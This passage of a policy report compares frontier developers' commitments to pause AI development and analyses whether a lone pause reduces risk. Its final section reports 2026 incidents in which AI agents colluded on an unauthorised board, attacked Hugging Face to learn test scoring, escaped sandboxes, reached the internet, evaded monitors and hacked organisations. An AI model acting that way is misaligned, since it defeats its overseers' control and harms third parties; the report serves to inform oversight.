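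The company would then announce the change and publish test results showing that its refusals and monitoring still beat the rival's. If it dropped the monitoring too, the total might rise to 6 per cent even though its safeguards were still better than the rival's. It would then meet the condition about staying ahead of the rival but fail the much more demanding one about overall risk.

The clause should seldom let a company weaken its controls on a model that might escape. Suppose the rival's model has a 4 per cent chance of escaping and OpenAI's has 0.5 per cent. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 4.5 per cent. If OpenAI relaxed its controls and its figure rose to 2 per cent, the combined chance would be about 5.9 per cent, because the rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. The clause nevertheless covers every tracked area, not only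 misuse, and might even apply to the halt at the Critical threshold, which the framework lists among its safeguard guidelines.

The clause has one clear advantage over Anthropic's Appendix A. OpenAI needs proof before it can loosen its safeguards, so it has to keep them if it cannot tell what a rival is doing. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it faces the same uncertainty.

OpenAI also does not say when the stricter safeguards would return, for example if the rival repaired its model. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but if the least careful developer became even less careful, OpenAI could weaken its own further and still meet that requirement. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but each in a series of small reductions could look harmless.

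A more serious weakness is that rivals' conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on public evidence of how other companies protect their models. It could therefore accept lighter safeguards because similar models are already on sale, without rigorously confirming anything or announcing an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal this, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes.

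The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expects the leadership to do whatever it wants and doubts that the group or the board would object successfully. The critic still calls the clause good, because promising to publicly admit a reduction in safeguards is better than reducing them quietly, and the clause could make such an admission easier. But the critic does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, and considers the whole framework too weak to constrain the company. According to the critic, OpenAI ignored its earlier framework's promise that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations.

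The clause addresses the worry about trust with a duty to share information, but how much that helps depends on the quality of the information. "Sufficiently minimize" has no agreed measure, so OpenAI could publish a comparison with its rival in terms it chose itself.

### Whether the clause survived 2026

OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds protections that bring the risk down. This rule has no exception for careless rivals, and it also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A model that OpenAI released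 under the adjustment clause would still have to pass this test, although OpenAI largely decides what level of risk is acceptable.

In August OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite came after OpenAI's model Astra approached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. This exposes a weakness in the promise to halt, which lasts only until OpenAI itself specifies a Critical standard.

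Monitoring takes computing power, which is also why the adjustment clause could become tempting. A rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that power for training or customers, and OpenAI's managers would have a ready argument for doing the same.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it posted in November, describes its safeguards, from sandboxes (sealed computing environments for testing) to the monitoring of released models, but there is no sign that the post replaces the framework. The April 2025 clause therefore still seems to be in force, though OpenAI could drop it or its conditions when it completes the rewrite.

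Outsiders have a better chance of checking developers' claims about safeguards than they did in 2025. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These embedded evaluators can test whether OpenAI's safeguards are as strong as it claims, but not whether a rival's are weaker. METR has also worked with Anthropic's internal data, so it might be able to compare the two companies' safeguards if both let it use what it learned.

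### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most human work, would become a race without time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

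Under the Charter, OpenAI would accept losing the race to a more careful developer. Keeping this promise would do more to end a race than any other provision in this section, because it would remove a leading competitor and put that competitor's staff and computers to work on the safer project.

However, the promise is hard to apply. OpenAI does not say who decides whether another project is value-aligned, or how anyone would estimate its chance of success. Companies disagree about what AGI is, and each has reasons to think its own project is the safest. The duty also applies only if the other project comes close "before we do", so OpenAI could avoid it by concluding that it was level or ahead. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its automated R&D threshold would at least raise the question of whether the Charter applied. To apply it, OpenAI would have to call its main competitor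 both safer and closer to success.

The Charter's promise to help also applies only if the leading project is careful. If a careless project were about to build AGI, OpenAI would not have to help it, and the promise would not settle whether OpenAI should race, pause or warn the public.

OpenAI's current principles do not include the Charter's promise to step aside for another project, as Euronews (2026) found when it compared the two documents. Altman (2026) set out the five principles in *Our principles* on 26 April: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The nearest passage to that promise is in the section on resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. He does not say what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to giving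 way.

The Charter still seems to have been on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company may not have formally withdrawn the promise. But in a policy agenda published that month, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guided its work. Although Altman promised in those principles to be transparent about when, how and why they change, he did not explain what had happened to the Charter's promise, so anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to it would first have to establish that it still applied.

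### The statement of 30 November 2026

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two principles for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. The industry should limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, though the limits could change over time. Developers should also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they move past each capability threshold.

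OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about 4, and one that gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of about 2. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and intends to publish its progress on the measure, despite the commercial sensitivity.

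Perplexity is attractive because a number is easier to compare than an argument about safety. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text in the same way, and a model that was trained on that text will do better. Training after the main run can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much training as before. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss part of the progress it was meant to control, so OpenAI has good reason to insist on other evaluations too.

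OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This test is more useful than a general promise of safety because a developer could fail it even if its model had never done anything harmful.

NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A company that doesn't know its rivals' standards can't rigorously confirm that they are worse, which makes the adjustment clause difficult to invoke honestly. The admission also supports OpenAI's case for common standards that every developer reports against.

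In the statement's strongest sentence, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. It attached no condition about rivals. But it did not say what evidence would show that control was being lost, or who would decide, so the commitment has the same weakness as Amodei's promise to stop. It also did not say whether it would follow the proposed limits if other companies rejected them.

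In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman, the head of a leading AI company, for worrying about a pace he could help to slow. Altman's own post about the statement partly addresses these criticisms. He called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew.

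Downes's objection applies to the limits as they stand. OpenAI has not proposed a number or named anyone who would refuse to raise it, and until somebody does, the developers can set the limit wherever they agree to. But he goes too far if he means that the proposal has no content, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that failed to do so.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

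The other large developers published their own frameworks in 2025. They revise these documents, so the wording in force in December 2026 may differ from the versions described here.

Google DeepMind gave itself the most open-ended exception. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them too. Anthropic reasoned similarly a year later. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not promise to confirm the facts about rivals, announce a change or stay ahead of the least careful company. It did say that it aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an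 unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The word "aimed" leaves it room to stay silent, but the statement does not depend on what rivals do.

Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent by other means. The framework has no separate escape clause, but the word "uniquely" can be read as one, because Meta could argue that its model was no longer unique if a rival had already released one that enabled the same catastrophe. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by measuring its biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model does not change whether OpenAI's model has crossed it.

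Microsoft stayed closest to the Seoul promise. Under its February 2025 framework, it would pause development and deployment if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and the pause would last until its methods caught up. The framework made no exception for rivals, so as written it required Microsoft to pause even if they continued. Microsoft would still decide what counted as sufficient mitigation.

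xAI's framework of August 2025 dealt mainly with emergencies. If the company learned of an imminent, seriously harmful event, including a loss of control over its system, its possible responses included notifying law enforcement and temporarily shutting the system down. These are sensible steps, but they come late. The invented developer with five months of safety work to do has an unproven model and no emergency, so a provision of this kind would not tell it to wait.

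Companies have kept the Seoul promise to different degrees. Microsoft kept it almost whole, OpenAI added an escape clause, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on what the rest of the field does, and Meta limited its promise to halt to dangers unique to its models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its version with recommendations to the industry and narrower commitments to delay. Companies can make these changes without breaking the law because the Seoul commitments were voluntary.

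The table compares the main provisions and notes whether each one tightens the developer's conduct, loosens it or requires the developer to speak.

| Developer and provision | Trigger | Action | Direction | Who decides | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Appendix A (2026) | A highly capable model, and evidence that rivals are far behind or all demonstrably safe | Delay until it has a strong safety case, loses its lead or matches its rivals | Tightens | Anthropic | Partly, through Risk Reports and outside reviewers |
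| OpenAI, adjustment clause (2025) | A rival's High or Critical system lacks comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, on four conditions | Loosens, and speaks | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Partly; it must announce the change and share evidence |
| OpenAI, Critical threshold (2025) | A model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Halt further development | Tightens | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Only with inside access |
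| OpenAI, Charter (2018; status unclear) | A careful project is close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist it | Tightens | Not stated | Outsiders would see the result, but could not easily judge the trigger |
| OpenAI, statement of 30 November 2026 | Building superintelligence would surrender human control | Never build it that way | Tightens | Not stated | No; OpenAI names no test for loss of control |
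| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | The field does not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt them either | Loosens | Google's internal councils | Hardly; it promises no announcement |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | A model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Aims to inform governments | Speaks | Google | Only the officials it told would know |
| Meta (February 2025) | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent | Stop development | Tightens, unless a rival's model removes the uniqueness | Meta's managers | Only with inside access |
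| Microsoft (February 2025) | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment | Tightens | Microsoft's executives | Only with inside access |
| xAI (August 2025) | An imminent, seriously harmful event | May notify law enforcement and shut the system down | Tightens, and speaks | xAI | Partly; users would notice a shutdown |

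## Does pausing alone reduce the danger?

Whether a unilateral pause like the one Microsoft promised protects the public depends mostly on how rivals respond. The pause stops one dangerous project for a while, but it may also make the remaining developers more reckless or more careful, and that effect can easily outweigh the direct one.

### The case against

Anthropic's argument that the least careful would set the pace is partly commercial, because a company that stops improving its models eventually loses customers to companies that keep improving theirs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's share offering, quotes the company's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

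The loss takes time, though. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that during a pause on new capabilities, a company could use all its computing power to serve existing models to customers. The paper is about a government-ordered pause, but a developer could do the same voluntarily and keep earning until a rival released something clearly better. Two months of this might cost little revenue, but two years could cost most of it.

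Lost influence may matter more. Amodei concedes that his race to the top works to some extent from behind, but he thinks the leader can pull others up more strongly. Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei said a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because work on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A developer that stopped for several years would have a similar problem, because its researchers would be studying models that other developers had surpassed.

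Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a partial answer in an essay on restraining AI development. A company that drops out of the race can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results with everyone. It would also still have the model it was worried about, which would remain useful to study for some months.

Rivals in other countries could continue too. Axios reported in July that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would give China the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei's September proposal was conditional on no slowdown letting China overtake the United States and its allies.

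Even a rival with far less computing power could catch up during a long pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Rivals might progress more slowly if the leader stopped, since they learn from it, but a pause lasting many years would need an agreement or some means of enforcement.

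Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the rewrite of Anthropic's policy that he led and doubts that a lone pause would make others take notice. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed a low risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that paused in this zone would have little evidence to show others, and Karnofsky expects that most people would think it was raising a false alarm. He also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity.

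A promise to pause can also distort the judgement meant to trigger it. Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little discernible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is a serious problem for any commitment that depends on the developer's own judgement, but it is as much a reason to have somebody else make that judgement as to drop the promise.

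### The case for

A developer cannot cause a catastrophe with a model it has not built, and nobody can steal that model either. The risk of theft partly reverses the argument that pausing helps foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from being able to keep out a major state's intelligence services, so a race to superhuman AI could give China the same abilities almost immediately. A developer that paused while it improved its security might have a larger lead when a lead matters most.

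The developer can also use the time for alignment research. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, but researchers at a company that paused alone could study the same models, even if they had less time.

However, any delay postpones the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Carlsmith uses rough figures to estimate how much this matters. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size is easy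 to achieve, at least for the first few years.

That calculation assumes that every company stops. If only one stops, its rivals will deliver most of the benefits on schedule, so the public loses much less from the delay. The public also gains less safety, because the rivals keep developing AI.

The pause would reduce the danger more if rivals responded by stopping too. They would have no reason to in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where going fast is better whatever the other side does. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be a different game, because a catastrophe would hurt the winner as well. In his example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. If one country gets there first, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. That country thinks its competitor is less safe, so it puts the chance at 60 per cent if the competitor wins. If neither rushes, the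 chance falls to 10 per cent.

If the competitor is rushing, the first country should rush as well, since this lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent and gives it the victory. If the competitor is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. The first country would have to value its own victory at more than 1.8 times the shared outcome (0.9 ÷ 0.5) to prefer rushing. Both countries can therefore settle into waiting or into rushing, and neither gains by changing course alone, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will rush can be self-fulfilling, and he thinks credibly signalling a willingness to wait makes cooperation more likely.

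A pause is a more credible signal than a speech because the developer gives something up, but others have to be able to see it. Tech Trenches objects that when Anthropic postponed a training run in November, nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Others also have to believe in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that a developer who thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does, and Karnofsky says something similar about some of Anthropic's competitors.

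The responses to Amodei's September essay give evidence for both views. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. But they were all responding to an essay, and might respond differently if an American company actually stopped. Rivals may also find it easier to follow an example than to negotiate a joint pause, since antitrust law can obstruct such an agreement.

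The moral argument for pausing doesn't depend on how other developers respond. Carlsmith's reasons for leaving the race include deciding that destroying humanity yourself is unacceptable even if somebody else will do it anyway, and acting as you hope everyone in your position would. A developer whose model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is imposing that chance on people who never agreed to it, even if another company is imposing a 10 per cent chance.

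This is a strong reply to the excuse that a rival would do the same. It is weaker if pausing would make a catastrophe more likely overall, because the people the developer refuses to endanger would be worse off. Someone who accepts the moral argument therefore still needs to estimate what rivals will do, unless they think causing a disaster is much worse than failing to prevent one.

### An illustrative calculation

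A hypothetical example shows how much the conclusion depends on the rivals. Suppose developers A, B and C are each working on a model, and the models have a 2, 5 and 10 per cent chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 16.2 per cent. Developer A, the most careful, is considering a pause.

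| What happens | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 2% | 5% | 10% | 16.2% |
| A pauses and the others carry on as before | 0% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| A pauses and returns with a safer model | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15.4% |
| A pauses and the others take more risks | 0% | 6% | 12% | 17.3% |
| A pauses and the others become more careful | 0% | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |
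| A leaves and a less careful newcomer replaces it | 8% | 5% | 10% | 21.3% |

If nobody reacts, A's pause lowers the joint risk by 1.7 percentage points. If B and C each become a fifth more dangerous, because they win A's customers or no longer feel pressure to match its standards, the joint risk is 1.1 points higher than before the pause. The benefit disappears once the rivals' risks rise by about an eighth. A pause by C alone, the least careful developer, would lower the joint risk much more, to 6.9 per cent, but C is also the least likely to consider pausing.

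Now suppose A's pause might persuade B and C to halt too, which would leave a total risk of 3 per cent. If they don't halt, they take more risks and the total is 17.3 per cent. The pause breaks even when the average of these two risks, weighted by their probabilities, equals the original 16.2 per cent. That happens when the chance that B and C halt is about 7.5 per cent. On these figures, A should pause if it sees even a one-in-ten chance that the others will follow.

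The threshold for *q* depends heavily on the assumptions. It is about 15 per cent if the others stop only briefly and 10 per cent of the danger remains. It is about 30 per cent if A's absence instead makes B and C much more dangerous, at 8 and 15 per cent, and a successful halt still leaves 3 per cent.

Opponents of a lone pause dispute that *q* reaches these thresholds. Karnofsky would put it very low while the evidence of danger remains unclear. Anthropic's argument also requires B and C to become more dangerous when A stops. In replying to Amodei, thezvi assumes the opposite. If a leader induces others to race, A's withdrawal could reduce the risks its rivals pose, as in the fifth row of the table, and the pause would be worthwhile even if no rival halted.

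Supporters can also dispute A's own estimate that its risk is 2 per cent, since a developer has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one. If the true figure is above about 3.3 per cent, A's pause lowers the joint risk even when B and C respond by taking more risks and nobody follows. This may be the most useful result for a real company, because an outside reviewer with access to the model could estimate A's risk, while nobody can measure *q* until a company tries a pause.

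The calculation also assumes that the three risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, a flaw that defeats A's safeguards always defeats B's and C's, and the joint risk is the largest of the three, 10 per cent. A's pause then does not directly reduce the risk, because C's model would have caused the same catastrophe. If B's and C's risks rise to 6 and 12 per cent in response to the pause, the joint risk rises by 2 percentage points, and *q* must be about 22 per cent for the pause to break even.

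However, when the risks share a cause, one fix could reduce them all. If A found a fix during the pause that halved its rivals' risks, and they adopted it, the joint risk in this extreme case would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. When the flaw is shared, most of a pause's benefit comes from what the researchers learn and pass on to other companies.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can hold back its model to do safety work without falling behind, as long as it resumes when the nearest rival catches up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, in which a developer stops even though others will overtake it.

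Suppose A, the invented developer, has a two-month lead and needs five months of safety work to cut its risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the work reduces risk at a steady rate, two months would bring A's risk to 1.4 per cent and the joint risk from 16.2 to 15.7 per cent. If A took all five months and the others did not react, the joint risk would be 14.9 per cent. If they became more dangerous while A was behind, as in the fourth row of the table, the joint risk would be 17.7 per cent even after A returned with its safer model. Pausing only for the two-month lead therefore achieves about two-fifths of the possible reduction in joint risk and gives competitors little opportunity to exploit the pause. A could reduce the risk further in those two months by doing the most informative tests first.

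The plan requires A to know how large its lead is, but A can't see its rivals' unreleased models. It may believe it is two months ahead when a rival is already level with it. A also has to gain that lead first. Carlsmith points out that if every developer races to build up time for safety, the lead may turn out to be small, and the racing will have made the dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

A developer can use up its lead only once, so it has to choose when to slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late, when AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves and mistakes would do more harm. But it also argues that a company or government that practises slowing down early will do it more competently later, and that one that waits for the ideal moment may change its mind or recognise the moment too late. In August, some of the group's members thought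 that starting to slow aggressively at once was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good.

How much of the lead a pause uses up depends on which work stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to compare two of Anthropic's measures. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

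These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the reason for the difference is plausible. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, then use the improvements when it starts. Profil reports in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* that Amodei expects smaller-scale work to recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it. A commitment only to "pause" could therefore have very different effects depending on which work stops.

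Using a lead to pause for safety work is most effective when the work takes about as long as the lead lasts. Karnofsky thinks that protecting a model from state-backed thieves could require a pause of years, while the leading American companies are often only months apart. A developer that paused alone would use up its lead with most of that work unfinished.

### Amodei, AI Futures and MIRI

People disagree about pausing partly because they have different pauses in mind. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

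Two of these reasons are weak arguments against a pause by one American company. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, the United States would probably still lead China, and the public would still receive most of the benefits. These reasons are better arguments against a national or global halt. His belief that safe AI is possible is relevant to any pause, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe enough to train or release. The objection that applies to a lone company is Anthropic's claim about what its rivals would do without it.

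Lifland replied to Amodei on 1 December on behalf of the AI Futures Project, proposing that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The country would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research and development only if the negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

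Lifland and Amodei hold fairly similar views of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Amodei put the lead at 6 to 12 months at best, according to Profil. The two men differ more on how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks making it very small will take many years. The American lead covers a large part of the time needed if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is, no country can do the work alone, and a pause is useful mainly as a way to start negotiations.

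In an illustrative case with no agreement, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if development continues at full speed, and at about 40 per cent under a strict American safety regime that still keeps the country ahead of China. That is a large reduction, but few people would accept the remaining risk if they had an alternative.

The weak point of Lifland's plan is the decision to resume. China would be catching up during the talks, so it would have a reason to prolong them whether or not it wanted a deal. The United States would have to judge China's intentions before the year ran out. A public deadline would help, as would early concessions that China could not easily reverse, such as admitting inspectors to its data centres.

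Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence. They expect a single company pausing alone to achieve almost nothing. According to the book's supplement, if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who preferred to keep the money flowing. They also claim that another company would take OpenAI's place, which corresponds to the last row of the table above. MIRI and Anthropic come close to agreeing that a lone pause accomplishes little, but MIRI concludes that governments must take the decision away from companies, while Anthropic concludes that it should itself stay at the frontier.

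Carlsmith takes a middle position. He wants the world to develop the ability to slow down and expects even temporary success to help, but he doesn't think safety researchers should abandon technical work to campaign for a halt. He also allows that restraint could do more harm than good even while a significant risk remained, for example if a democratic country lost its lead to an authoritarian one or if enforcement concentrated too much power. A pause by one company largely avoids the danger of concentrated power, because it doesn't require policing other developers.

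Different evidence should change each of these views. Amodei would have less reason to call a pause infeasible if a major rival publicly matched one. Karnofsky already accepts that stopping alone to sound the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the political situation. A demonstration of danger that persuaded sceptics outside the company would bring him much closer to supporting that.

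Lifland would have less reason to insist on a deal with China if researchers learned within a year or two to show, with high confidence, that a very capable model has no hidden goals. Proof that China was secretly racing during a pause would also move him towards resuming development. Carlsmith's support for delay depends mainly on how much safer each additional month of work makes the next model, so he would have less reason to support it if researchers ran out of useful work.

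MIRI's objection is the easiest to test on a single company. The claim that another company always fills the gap would look much weaker if a developer paused, withstood pressure from its investors, and found after a year that no competitor had taken over its staff, customers and computing power. A company that abandoned its pause within weeks under pressure from its board or investors would support MIRI's objection.

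## Pauses that developers made on their own in 2026

No frontier developer stopped all its work in 2026, so nobody has yet tested MIRI's claim that a company which did so would be replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic made smaller pauses, lasting between 11 days and about four months, in which they stopped certain kinds of training, held back certain models or postponed a training run. Several of these pauses began after a company discovered that its AI agents had broken out of a test.

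### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated and reported in August that OpenAI's agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

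OpenAI responded by pausing deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported on 18 August. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. Many tasks involve running software, so a model can do damage during training, long before customers use it. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected organisations.

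The next pause began on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped any internal use that let them operate software tools. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after barring internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of the new restrictions.

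Those agents succeeded several times. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. One flaw they exposed was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Programmers had corrected the error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI says that before resuming training, it fixed the flaws the agents found.

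Ending the pause after these tests was better than ending it on a set date, because the tests checked for the failure that had caused the pause. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist. OpenAI also judged the results itself. It described the tests and the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

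A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

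Before training resumed, OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Shelving the model probably had a more immediate commercial cost than the training pauses, because it was only weeks from launch. OpenAI could still offer GPT-6 Astra.

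### Anthropic's hold on Mythos and its summer halt

Anthropic's longest hold on a model release began before any of these incidents. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. The Next Web's timeline of the company's first six months of 2026 records that Anthropic later called for a coordinated industry slowdown and then released the model anyway.

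A developer that withholds a model from the public gives up sales and publicity but can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic may therefore have lost much of its commercial lead over the four months, but less of its technical lead. The model also remained exposed to theft, as the unauthorised access showed, and withholding a model protects the public from misuse only if the company can keep other people out.

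Anthropic made a different kind of pause after a review of 141,000 of its evaluation runs found that Claude had hacked into three organisations. It announced the findings on 30 July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, making it the second leading developer to disclose such a pause. Anthropic's own post of 31 August described a narrower pause, in which the company halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Work in lower-risk environments could presumably continue, so "paused training" overstates what stopped.

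### The November measures

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions together. Some press reports merged them, but they had different causes and would end in different ways.

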